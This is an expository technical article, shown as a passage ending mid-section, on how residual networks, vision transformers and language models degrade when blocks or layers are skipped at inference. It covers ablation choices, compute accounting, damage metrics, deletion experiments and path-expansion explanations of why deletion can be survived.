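# Graceful degradation in deep networks when inference compute is cut after training

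## What is cut, and how the loss is measured

In engineering, graceful degradation means that a system keeps working at a reduced level after losing a part. For example, a building on its backup generator dims the lights and slows the lifts. In deep learning, the term describes a trained neural network whose performance worsens gradually as more of its computation is left out.

A deep network passes its input through a sequence of stages, often several dozen, each of which transforms the numbers it receives using weights fixed during training. Running the trained network on new inputs is called inference, and it normally takes as much arithmetic for an easy input as for a hard one. An operator short of computing power can skip some of that arithmetic, after which the output may barely change or may become no better than guessing.

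Such results are hard to compare. One way of deleting a component can make it seem nine times as important as another way does, and a cut that removes 30% of the arithmetic can save less time than one that removes 16%. The definitions therefore come before the findings.

### The residual block

In a plain chain of layers, each layer computes y = f(x) and passes on only y, so there is only one route from input to output. If a layer is removed, the next one receives inputs unlike any it received during training, and the error carries through every later layer. VGG, a 2014 image classifier with this design, drops to chance accuracy when it loses a single layer.

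Most deep networks since 2015 use a different unit, the residual block, which adds its output to its input:

y = x + f(x)

A residual block computes y = x + f(x). If f is removed, y = x, so the next block still receives the input, but without the correction f(x). This design was popularized to make very deep networks trainable, and its tolerance of deletion was a by-product.

After L blocks, the output is the original input plus f₁ + f₂ + … + f_L, where each term is computed from the running total at that point. Deleting block k damages the output both by removing f_k and by changing the running total that every later block reads, which shifts the later terms.

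The transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, consists of residual blocks. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, write one transformer layer as two of them in sequence:

Z = X + attention(X)

next X = Z + feed-forward(Z)

The attention block moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward block then works on each position separately. "Skipping a layer" normally means leaving out both. Removing attention alone also changes the feed-forward block's input, because that block normally reads what attention has just added. The Pythia models, a family of open language models, are an exception. Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass* that they compute both blocks from the same input and add the two results, so a layer's feed-forward block receives the same input whether or not that layer's attention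 ran.

The addition works only if x and f(x) have the same shape, so a few stages lack a bypass. SwinV2, an image transformer, has merging stages that halve the image resolution and double the width of the data. Skipping these stages requires building a replacement.

### What can be left out

A cut can be written as a set of switches. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (Viespoli and Nanni, 2026) multiplies the output of each attention block and each feed-forward block by 1 to run the block or 0 to skip it. Each layer has one block of each kind, so two zeros skip the whole layer and one zero skips half of it. DINOv2, an image model with 40 layers, has 80 such blocks, so "40 removed" can mean half the network or all of it, depending on whether the result counts blocks or layers.

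Early exit is the special case in which all the skipped layers come at the end. The network runs its first layers, then goes straight to the output step. Elhoushi and colleagues treat an exit at a fixed layer as equivalent to skipping every layer after it.

Other cuts remove only part of a block. An attention block combines the results of several heads that work in parallel, so switching one off removes part of f(x) and keeps the rest. In a mixture-of-experts network, the feed-forward step has many alternative versions, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). An operator can make the router pick fewer experts or disable some experts entirely. A cut can also reduce the network's width. The data at each position is a long list of numbers, called channels, and keeping only some of them shrinks every weight matrix they touch. In image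 networks that slide small filters over the picture, each filter produces one channel, so dropping filters also reduces width.

Any of these cuts may be fixed in advance or depend on the input. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) describes a common rule for input-dependent cuts. After each layer, the system makes a provisional prediction, takes the probability of the most likely answer as a confidence score, and stops at the first layer where that score passes a threshold. A fixed cut uses the same amount of compute for every input, but under a confidence rule the amount varies, so the compute budget, meaning the share of the full network's arithmetic that runs, becomes an average over the inputs received.

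The loss depends on what happens after the cut as well as on the cut itself. A zero-shot cut leaves the remaining weights unchanged, while healing adds a short training run to repair the mismatch the cut creates. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed two to seven layers from small language models and healed them with a standard one million tokens of text, which took only 239 to 371 weight updates.

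Some experiments fall between a zero-shot score, which measures what the network tolerates as it stands, and a healed score, which measures what a little training can recover. In these, the experimenter freezes the network and trains only a small attachment to it. In Viespoli and Nanni's results, ViT-Base, an image transformer with 12 layers, scores 80.3% on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, but only 3.3% with four layers removed and no retraining. Viespoli and Nanni then gave the network with the same four layers missing a new output layer, trained for five passes over the data, on each of twelve other image datasets. It averaged 77.3%, against 79.3% for the full network. The two pairs of figures are not strictly comparable, because the datasets are different and mostly have far fewer categories. Still, much of the useful information had evidently survived the cut in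 a form that the old output layer could not use.

### What goes in place of the missing output

Removing a block requires choosing a value to add in place of its output. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network compute, call removing a component "ablation", and they have argued for years about which replacement value to use.

The obvious way to remove a component is to set its output to zero, which in a residual network amounts to skipping the block. This choice is arbitrary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to suppose zero is a neutral state for a component. A head might add nearly the same large vector on every input, and later blocks might have adjusted to it. Setting the head's output to zero removes that constant along with everything else. The common alternatives are to use the component's average output over many inputs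 or its output on some other input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes these substitutes as deleting the information that varies between inputs and preserving whatever stays constant.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) split the damage from replacing a component's output into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by the substitute, either because it carries information about a different input or because it is inconsistent with the rest of the network and puts later blocks into states that never arose in training. To isolate deletion, they used gradient descent to search for the single constant that does the least damage. Any further loss from substituting zero, an average or a value taken from another input must be spoofing, since none of those contains information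 about the current input either.

They tested this on GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model, with a task that requires completing a sentence about two people with the right name. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 33% of the loss under the average value, 18% of the loss under a borrowed value, and 11% of the loss under zero. So on this narrow task, roughly nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero replacement came from the choice of zero as the replacement.

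Zeroing can also understate the loss. Oskin took a small language model and identified, for each prediction, the few components that contribute most to it. Replacing only those components changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with averages and 75% with borrowed values, so the choice of replacement made little difference. When Oskin instead kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with borrowed values. Oskin's explanation is that most of what the model adds at a given position pushes away from the token it ends up predicting, and zeroing everything else removes that push too. Together, these results suggest to me that the choice of replacement matters more when more of the model is cut, though one small model is thin evidence.

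When the only aim is to save compute, a removed block's output can be replaced with zero, which takes no compute, or with a stored constant, which takes one addition. Cuts made for speed therefore nearly always use zero, and the reported loss combines the effect of the missing information with the disturbance caused by the zeros. This total is the right figure for an operator, who faces both effects, but it overstates how much the block contributed.

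### Counting the budget

The simplest measure of what is cut is the share of layers skipped. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the skip ratio as (L − ℓ)/L for a network of L layers that stops after layer ℓ, and treats it as a potential speed-up. When all layers take the same amount of compute, the time saved can be close to this ratio. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports an exit that skips the last five of a language model's 26 blocks (19%) and cuts generation time by 18%, from 52.6 milliseconds to about 43.

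A finer count adds up arithmetic operations, usually called FLOPs. This accounts for blocks of unequal size, but it treats every operation as taking the same time. Viespoli and Nanni measured arithmetic, speed, and energy per image on the same graphics processor. Here are their results for removing 12 half-layers of one kind.

| Network and blocks removed | Arithmetic removed | Measured speed | Energy saved per image |
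|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, attention | 11% | 1.12× | 10% |
| DINOv2, feed-forward | 19% | 1.23× | 19% |
| SwinV2, attention | 16% | 1.34× | 25% |
| SwinV2, feed-forward | 30% | 1.08× | 7% |

The columns agree on DINOv2 but not on SwinV2, where the feed-forward cut removes almost twice as much arithmetic yet saves far less time. Viespoli and Nanni suggest that SwinV2's attention, which divides the image into windows, involves many small operations that take longer than expected from their arithmetic.

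Graphics processors handle channels in groups, so narrowing a network one channel at a time reduces its arithmetic linearly but its running time in steps, as *Structural Pruning via Latency-Saliency Knapsack* (2022) shows. In the same paper, two layers of the image classifier ResNet-50 need nearly identical arithmetic, but one runs 60% slower. Removing whole layers tends to give a larger speed-up. In *Effective Layer Pruning Through Similarity Metric Perspective* (2024), removing about a thousand filters by deleting entire layers gave a speed-up 11 percentage points higher than removing them one by one.

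Layer counts and FLOPs are still useful, and most research reports them because they do not depend on the machine. But a claim about what a cut saves in practice has to be based on measured running time.

### Scoring the damage

Accuracy, the share of test questions the network answers correctly, is the most familiar measure, but it is coarse. It changes only when the network's top answer changes, so the network can become much less certain before its accuracy changes.

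Loss is more sensitive. For language models it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 6 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among six tokens. Because of the exponential, a large rise in loss produces a much larger rise in perplexity. When Elhoushi and colleagues skipped every other layer of an ordinarily trained model with 3.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the loss rose from 1.73 to 6.45 and the perplexity from under 6 to about 630.

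Accuracy and loss both need correct answers to compare with. An alternative that doesn't need them is to measure how often the cut network's top prediction matches the full network's. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used a measure of this kind in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, and found that language models retained 72–95% of the original's prediction accuracy after a layer was deleted or two neighbouring layers were swapped. However, measuring agreement counts it as damage when the cut network corrects one of the full network's mistakes.

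Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares whole probability distributions where agreement compares only the top choice. With p for the full network's next-token probabilities and q for the cut network's,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the distributions match, and it grows fastest when the cut network gives very low probability to tokens that the full network favours.

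Researchers usually report the average over many prompts, which can hide severe degradation on some of them. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) overwrote one middle layer of GPT-2-Medium with the weights of its neighbour. The mean divergence over 100 prompts was 0.036, small enough for Garcia to class the layers as interchangeable, but the maximum was 0.25, about seven times the mean.

Some studies ignore the output and look for layers whose internal activations resemble those of other layers, assuming that such layers are redundant. Garcia tested this on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers. Deleting layer 7, chosen with a standard similarity measure, raised perplexity by 9.6%. Deleting layer 17, chosen with a test that swaps two layers and measures the KL divergence of the output, raised it by 2.5%. Measuring similarity takes little compute and is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but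 the final choice has to be based on the output.

A last difficulty is that a cut can show no significant difference in accuracy and may still cause a meaningful loss. Across Viespoli and Nanni's twelve datasets, DINOv2 with 12 of its 40 layers removed showed no detectable difference from the full network. Yet the 90% confidence interval for the typical change in accuracy ran from a loss of 3.6 percentage points to a gain of 1.4, so the data could not exclude a loss that most users would notice. With eight layers removed, the interval ran from −0.9 to +0.6, inside the two-point margin that Viespoli and Nanni had set beforehand, so only the eight-layer cut can be called equivalent to the full network.

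### Retention, and the correction for chance

To compare tests with different scales, researchers divide the cut network's score by the full network's and call the ratio retention. Retention is misleading whenever guessing earns a fairly high score.

Suppose a test offers four options per question, and a cut lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.46. Retention is 0.46/0.60, or 0.77, which sounds like a loss of about a quarter. But a network that knows nothing still scores 0.25. The full network beat guessing by 0.35 and the cut network beats it by 0.21. Chance-corrected retention is the ratio of those margins:

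(0.46 − 0.25) / (0.60 − 0.25) = 0.60

So 40% of the measurable ability has gone.

The gap between raw and chance-corrected retention can be much wider in practice. Dhoka and colleagues removed two of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and gave it a four-option knowledge test. Raw retention was 0.76, but corrected retention was −0.05, so the cut model did no better than guessing. The corrected figure is unreliable, however, because it is a ratio that divides by the full model's margin above chance. The full model scored 0.32, a margin of only 0.07, and the sampling error on 300 questions is about 0.03. The test therefore provides little evidence about either the full or the cut model.

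Retention can also exceed 1. Healing sometimes teaches a format that the full network handled badly, so Dhoka and colleagues cap each score at 1 before averaging, since beating the original is not recovery. Retention can also exceed 1 because the full network's score is too low to be a fair baseline. On a set of 300 microscope images, Viespoli and Nanni's full DINOv2 failed to learn the task in the short training run and put every image in one category, scoring 41.7%. With eight feed-forward blocks removed, it scored 85%. The resulting retention of 204% reflects the failed baseline far more than any benefit of the cut.

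### Reading a prediction from the middle

Early exit needs a prediction from a layer that never had to produce one. The residual design makes this easy. The list of numbers that flows between blocks has the same length at every depth, so the final step of a language model, which multiplies that list by an "unembedding" matrix W to give a score for each token in the vocabulary, can run on it anywhere:

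scores at layer ℓ = W · h(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the state after layer ℓ. The scores are called logits, and the technique is called the logit lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces it to a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist. Applying it at every layer shows how the prediction forms from layer to layer.

The readings from early layers are often gibberish. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the state at layer 2, for example, may hold information about word position in directions that W does not pick up. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) corrects for this by training a small translation step for each layer to bring that layer's reading as close as possible to the final prediction in KL divergence.

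Both lenses need careful handling when used for interpretability. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model uses, and that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. This concern mostly doesn't apply to early exit, because if the network stops at layer 10, the reading at layer 10 is the output. The logit lens is equivalent to zero-shot early exit, and a tuned lens is equivalent to early exit with a trained attachment, which can make a large difference. The 26-block model in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* that stopped five blocks early used a trained map of 5.3 million parameters at the exit and scored 0.618, against 0.619 for the full network.

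Wei and colleagues use the same readings to measure how soon a model's intermediate predictions resemble its final ones, and they combine this measure with the skip ratio into a single early-exit adaptability score.

### What counts as graceful

Measuring a network at a single level of cutting cannot show whether it degrades gracefully. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) recommends judging a method by several cut networks at different points on the curve of quality against efficiency. ViT-Base loses 7 points of accuracy when one layer is removed and almost all of its accuracy when four are removed. DINOv2 keeps 98.4% of its score with 10 layers removed. The horizontal axis should show the share of the network removed, since four layers are a third of ViT-Base and a tenth of DINOv2. Even on that scale, the two curves are very different.

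Summarizing the curve in one number is misleading at the extremes. Viespoli and Nanni compute the percentage of accuracy lost for each percent of speed gained, where lower is better. Removing 16 layers from DINOv2 lowers its average accuracy over the twelve datasets from 82.0% to 81.0%, for a ratio of 0.019. Removing all 40 layers lowers the average to 27.7%, but the network runs 74 times as fast, so its ratio is 0.009, which counts as better. Viespoli and Nanni note that the ratio is meaningful only for moderate cuts.

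Even when performance falls smoothly as compute is cut, it may be well below what the same compute could achieve. The other fair comparison is therefore with a smaller network fully trained at the reduced size. Elhoushi and colleagues' 3.9-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 6.45 when they skipped every other layer without retraining. Their ordinary 1.8-billion-parameter model, which needs roughly as much arithmetic as that half-network, had a loss of 1.85, even though it had seen less text, because each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

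The smaller network needs its own training run and its own space in memory, and an operator who wants a third setting needs a third network. A cut network that performs nearly as well as the smaller one would therefore still be useful. In the same study, ordinary models of 906, 503 and 271 million parameters reached losses of 1.95, 2.11 and 2.29. Each step down nearly halves the network and raises the loss by 0.16 to 0.18, so a cut to half the budget that raises the loss by much more than that wastes compute.

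## Deleting blocks from image classifiers

Most later work on deletion starts from an experiment by Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They trained three image classifiers in the standard way, without preparing them for missing parts. Two were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. One of these was a 110-layer residual network with 54 residual blocks, and the other was a 15-layer VGG network, which has no bypasses. The third classifier was a 200-layer residual network with 66 blocks, trained on ImageNet.

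They then deleted parts of the trained networks and measured the error without retraining. Deleting a residual block left only its bypass. Deleting a VGG layer connected its two neighbours directly, so they had given every VGG layer 128 channels to make the shapes match.

### One block at a time

Deleting any single VGG layer raised the error to about 90%, the rate for random guessing among ten categories. In the 110-layer residual network, deleting a single block usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the downsampling blocks, which reduce the image's resolution. The bypass around such a block has to reshape the input, so Veit and colleagues kept the reshaping step and deleted the rest, and the error rose modestly. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, with larger rises at the downsampling blocks.

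The two CIFAR-10 networks differ in depth as well as design, so one VGG layer is a fifteenth of its network and one residual block is a fifty-fourth. That difference is unlikely to explain why accuracy fell to chance after every VGG layer deletion but after no residual block deletion.

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, had run a similar test a year earlier on highway networks, a close relative of residual networks. A highway layer computes

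y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x))

where T is a learned gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the input the layer transforms. Forcing T to 0 makes the layer copy its input. In a 50-layer network for recognizing handwritten digits, closing any one of layers 15 to 45 had almost no effect, and about 60% of the layers contributed nothing to the result. In a 50-layer network for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories of photographs, closing any of the first 40 or so layers noticeably worsened performance. The design was the same in both cases, so the harder task had left fewer idle layers. Srivastava and colleagues scored these cuts on the training images, which means the results describe what each network used to fit its training data.

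### Several blocks at once

Veit and colleagues next deleted random sets of blocks from the 54-block network. The error rose smoothly with the number of blocks deleted, reaching about 20% after 10 deletions. After 20, the loss of accuracy was severe.

They describe the loss up to ten deletions as slight, which seems generous, since ten deletions more than tripled the full network's error of 6.10%. The cut network retained about 85% of the full network's accuracy, or 83% after correcting for chance.

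Deleting blocks looks even worse when compared with training a smaller network. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 at several depths, five times each. Their 68-layer network, with 33 blocks, averaged 6.33% error, and their 24-layer network, with 11 blocks, averaged 7.76%. The network that lost ten blocks still had 44, yet it made more than twice as many errors as the 11-block network. CIFAR-10 evidently does not need 44 blocks, so most of the damage must come from removing blocks whose output the remaining blocks were trained to use.

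Veit and colleagues also reordered blocks by swapping randomly chosen pairs. The error again rose smoothly as the new order departed further from the original, which is odd if each block builds on the specific work of the block before it. They swapped only blocks with matching shapes, though, and did not move the downsampling blocks. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, point out that this keeps each swap within a single stage, meaning a run of blocks that work at the same resolution, so a block from the end of the network never ran at the start.

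Vision transformers have no such stages, so their layers can run in any order. *LayerShuffle* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2024) ran all the layers of two 12-layer transformers in random order. Their ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.6% and 81.2% to 0.13% and 0.12%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Further training with a new random order for each batch of images raised the random-order scores to 62.8% and 66.6%, but lowered the scores in the original order to 75.2% and 76.6%. An ordinary network therefore seems to tolerate local reordering but not a complete shuffle.

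### How much of the network training uses

The deletion tests led Veit and colleagues to ask which paths through the network matter during training. At each block, a path can go through f or take the bypass, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ paths, most of which go through f in about 27 blocks. Training adjusts the weights using gradients, which are computed backwards from the output and measure how each weight affects the error.

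"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" measured how much gradient reaches the input along paths of different lengths. For each length k, it ran a batch of images forward through the whole trained network, then sent the gradient backward through the residual branch f in k randomly chosen blocks and through the bypass in all the others. It repeated this 1,000 times per length, recording the gradient's size at the input. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially as k grew. Multiplying its average size by the number of paths of each length showed that nearly all of the total gradient came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

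This is an estimate, because the multiplication adds gradient magnitudes as though all the gradients pointed the same way. The measurements also come from a trained network, but the conclusion is about training.

Veit and colleagues tested the conclusion more directly by training a 54-block network from scratch, running only 23 randomly chosen blocks on each batch, so that the typical path passed through about 11.5 blocks. They report no significant difference between its error of 5.96% and the 6.10% from ordinary training. Abdi and Nahavandi trained five 110-layer networks, whose errors averaged 6.02% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, so a gap of 0.14 points is about what repeating the same training run can produce.

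The long paths are thus unnecessary for training on CIFAR-10, but this does not show that 23 blocks are enough to run the finished network. Each batch trained a different set of 23, so all 54 blocks learned something, and deleting just 20 blocks from the ordinarily trained network ruined its accuracy.

Veit and colleagues also repeated the single-block deletions on a network trained with layer dropout, which leaves out random blocks during training. Layer dropout improved tolerance only slightly, mostly at the downsampling blocks. They conclude that residual networks do not depend on individual blocks even without layer dropout. But single deletions had barely hurt the ordinary network, so there was little room for improvement, and the result does not show how much layer dropout helps when 10 or 20 blocks are missing.

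### What deletion leaves unexplained

These tests show that an ordinary residual network classifies about as well, on average, after losing almost any one block, but they do not show why. Veit and colleagues interpret the smooth curves as the behaviour of an ensemble of many short paths that do not strongly depend on one another. Greff and colleagues interpret the same results as a sign that the blocks within a stage successively refine one estimate, so that losing a block leaves a rougher estimate. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) attributes the tolerance to each block's addition being small relative to its input. Under all three accounts, a network should survive the loss of one block, so the deletion curves alone cannot distinguish between them.

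Average error rates also don't show which images are affected, and a block that seems dispensable on average may be essential for a minority of inputs. Veit and colleagues deleted the same blocks for every image. *BlockDrop* (2017) attributes the rise in error after several deletions to this, arguing that the best set of blocks to drop differs from image to image. The highway networks offer some support, since on CIFAR-100 most gates were active on average over the training set, but only a few were active for any single image.

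### Resetting a layer to its starting weights

Deleting a layer removes both its operation and whatever it has learned. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) removed only what a layer had learned. They saved each network's random initial weights, trained the network, and then reset one layer to its saved weights, so the layer still ran. They called a layer "critical" if resetting it ruined the network's accuracy and "ambient" if resetting it made almost no difference.

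In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the layers near the input were critical, but those near the output were largely ambient, meaning that resetting one to its random starting weights did little harm. Deleting one of these later layers still ruins the network's accuracy. The network therefore needs a layer of the right form in that position, but depends little on what that layer learned in training.

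The particular random values can matter too. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, resetting any layer but the first to its own starting values largely preserved accuracy, but giving any layer new random values did not, presumably because the other layers had adapted to the specific values they trained alongside. Residual blocks that could be reset to their starting values without much loss could generally be given new random values too, perhaps because the bypass carries most of the signal.

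In residual networks, the critical layers were spread through the network, typically near the start of each stage. Zhang and colleagues reset each of the remaining blocks in turn and averaged the resulting errors. For comparison, they trained networks without any of those blocks.

| Network | Error of full network | Average error with one block reset | Error when trained without the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
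| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% | 41.50% |

The two networks have the same values in the last column because both reduce to the same network, with a single block in each stage. That small network is less than one percentage point worse than the full ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, but almost ten points worse on ImageNet. Part of the tolerance on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from using a very deep network on an easy task. Smaller residual networks such as ResNet-18 also had more sensitive blocks on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

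These networks were trained without batch normalization or weight decay, two standard techniques that would have cut ResNet-152's CIFAR-10 error to 4.7%. The division into critical and ambient layers remained pronounced when Zhang and colleagues added these techniques.

Resetting several layers together was generally harmful, even when resetting each one alone was not. Resetting all the ambient blocks of ResNet-152 at once gave poor results on CIFAR-10. Resetting every other block worked much better, so about half the layers could be reset at once if they were chosen well.

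### Vision transformers

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) repeated the deletion tests on vision transformers in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. Deleting any single layer except the first caused no substantial loss of accuracy. They then kept the first layer and deleted random sets of the others, drawing 25 sets for each number of layers deleted. Accuracy declined gradually as they deleted more layers, and it declined faster in small models than in large ones.

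Models pretrained on more images before fine-tuning on ImageNet were less tolerant of block deletion. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that a model with more to learn uses more of its capacity, which fits the difference between easy and hard tasks in the earlier networks.

They also tried a partial cut in which image patches could not exchange information with one another, only with the "class token", an extra position from which the network reads its answer. This had little effect in the last few layers but caused a significant loss in the first few.

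Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, deleted random sets of blocks from networks trained on ImageNet. ViT-B, which has 12 blocks, fell to nearly zero accuracy after losing a third of them. ViT-L, which has 24, scored about 75% after losing the same share, as did RepLKNet, a convolutional residual network with unusually large filters. Depth seems to help even when the same share of blocks is removed, although ViT-L is also wider than ViT-B.

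Chen and colleagues left the standard ResNet out of this test because it was "much more fragile" than ViT-B. That fits the results in *Adaptive ResNet Architecture for Distributed Inference in Resource-Constrained IoT Systems* (2023), where a ResNet-50 with 94.73% accuracy became unacceptably inaccurate once more than two of its 16 blocks were missing. The bypass makes deletion possible, but it doesn't guarantee that a network will stay accurate without many of its blocks.

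Training also affects how many blocks a network can lose. Viespoli and Nanni compared ViT-Base with DeiT-Base, which has the same architecture. DeiT-Base was trained only on the standard ImageNet images, with heavy random alterations, while ViT-Base was first trained on a much larger collection. DeiT-Base tolerated roughly twice as many block removals before its accuracy collapsed. This agrees with the finding that more training data reduces tolerance, though the alterations may have contributed to the difference.

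DINOv2 complicates the picture because it was trained on 142 million images and is the network most tolerant of block deletion in the same study. It is also the deepest and was trained without labels, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of data.

Viespoli and Nanni ran 512 unlabelled images through each network and removed the parts whose output was most similar to their input. Removing ten whole layers from DINOv2 barely lowered its accuracy, but removing ten attention blocks alone cut it to 83.7% of the original, and removing ten feed-forward blocks alone cut it to 89.5%. One possible explanation is that the two halves of a layer partly offset each other, so deleting both changes the sum passed to later layers less than deleting one. SwinV2, by contrast, kept 96.2% of its accuracy without eight attention blocks but declined after losing only a few whole layers.

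## Mathematical accounts of why deletion can be survived

Writing out a residual network's computation shows where the ensemble, refinement and small-addition explanations of the deletion curves hold. It also gives an upper limit on the damage a deletion can do, but that limit is usually very high.

### The path expansion

Take three residual blocks with input y₀. Substituting each block's output into the next gives

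y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

The structure is easiest to see if each block only multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, so that fᵢ(y) = Aᵢy. With I for the bypass, which leaves its input unchanged, the brackets multiply out:

y₃ = (I + A₃)(I + A₂)(I + A₁)y₀

= y₀ + A₁y₀ + A₂y₀ + A₃y₀ + A₂A₁y₀ + A₃A₁y₀ + A₃A₂y₀ + A₃A₂A₁y₀

Expanding three linear residual blocks, (I + A₃)(I + A₂)(I + A₁)y₀, gives eight terms. Each term is one path through the network, and n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. Deleting block 2 removes the four terms that contain A₂ and leaves the other four intact. A plain network without skip connections has only the term A₃A₂A₁y₀, so deleting any block breaks it. Veit and colleagues use this to explain why their residual network survived deletions that ruined VGG.

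Deleting a block halves the number of paths, so deleting ten of 54 blocks leaves 2⁻¹⁰ of them, or about 0.1%. The 2016 paper mistakenly gives this share as roughly 10⁻⁶, which is the share left after twenty deletions.

The network kept about 85% of its accuracy after losing 99.9% of its paths, so the paths cannot all matter equally. Veit and colleagues answer that deletions mostly remove long paths, while the short ones do most of the work. A path through x blocks survives d deletions only if none of its blocks is among those deleted, so the surviving share is C(n − d, x) / C(n, x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. For 54 blocks:

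| Blocks on the path | Share left after 10 deletions | Share left after 20 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 63% |
| 5 | 34% | 8.8% |
| 11 | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 1.5% | 0.005% |

After ten deletions, only about 1.9% of the effective paths survive, meaning the paths 5 to 17 blocks long that carry nearly all the gradient. Veit and colleagues write that many of these paths remain valid, which is true of the absolute number. An ensemble of independent predictors could lose 98% of its members and still do well if it started with enough of them, so the ensemble interpretation depends on whether the paths behave like independent predictors.

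### Why the paths are not separate voters

In an ordinary ensemble, each member has its own weights, so the members make partly different mistakes. The paths of a residual network share theirs. In the three-block example, deleting block 2 removes

(I + A₃)A₂(I + A₁)y₀

which is four paths, all containing A₂. If A₂ is close to zero, half the paths disappear and the output barely changes. If A₂ is large, half the paths disappear and the output may change completely. The path count is the same in both cases, so it cannot predict the damage. Nor can it explain why deleting a downsampling block did more harm than deleting an ordinary one.

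Real blocks are also nonlinear, so the terms don't separate. Suppose a block squares its input and receives 1 from the bypass and 0.1 from the previous block. Its output is 1.1² = 1.21, but squaring the two inputs separately and adding gives 1.01. The 0.20 difference comes from the product of the two inputs (2 × 1 × 0.1), so it belongs to neither path alone. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the split into 2ⁿ input-to-output paths is exact for linear networks, but nonlinear blocks leave a remainder that need not vanish. In some of the paper's experiments the remainder was small, and the sum of the paths pointed in almost the same direction as the network's real output.

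Chen, Xu and colleagues also note that the forward computation, as written, is a sum whose number of terms grows only linearly with depth. The exponential count is exact for the gradient, because the chain rule multiplies matrices of the form I + (derivative of f), and their product expands into 2ⁿ terms. The path picture is therefore better justified for training, where Veit and colleagues measured path lengths, than for deletions from a finished network.

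The best defence of the ensemble reading comes from Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, who concede that the paths share parameters. They multiply every block's output by a small number λ and expand in powers of λ:

output of the blocks = z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + …

Here z is the input to the first block, and the second sum runs over pairs with i before j. The first-order terms are n separate blocks applied to the same input, which is close to a real ensemble. The second-order terms only approximate two-block paths, because they replace the later block with a linear approximation based on its derivative Fⱼ′.

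This formula gives a better estimate of what a deletion removes. Each block appears in 1/n of the first-order terms and 2/n of the second-order terms. In a 54-block network those shares are 1.9% and 3.7%, well below half. If λ = 1/n, each order becomes roughly an average, and the higher orders stay small even though they contain most of the terms.

Ordinary networks have no such λ, and the expansion is useful only when the blocks' contributions are small. Dherin and Munn found that setting λ = 1/n let them train networks thousands of layers deep without normalization layers, which normally keep activations from growing out of control. Test accuracy was lower than with normalization, but values nearer 1/√n recovered much of the difference, although they fit the ensemble description less well.

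Abdi and Nahavandi put several functions side by side in each block and compared networks with 1.7 million parameters on CIFAR-10. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had 6.42% error, against 6.37% for a comparable 110-layer residual network. They take this as support for the ensemble reading, since a shallow network with many paths matched a deep one. But an 8-layer network with 23 functions per block had 7.37% error, although it has more paths by their counting rule (2⁶⁹ against 2⁶⁰ for the 14-layer network). The experiment shows that this task does not need 110 layers, but the number of paths does not explain the accuracies.

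### Small corrections to a running estimate

Greff and colleagues object that the ensemble interpretation does not explain how a block can work when its input depends on the path taken. In their account, the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate and the later blocks refine it. If one block is deleted, the next still receives the kind of input it was trained on, only less accurate. This also explains why the blocks that change resolution matter more, since each one starts a new representation.

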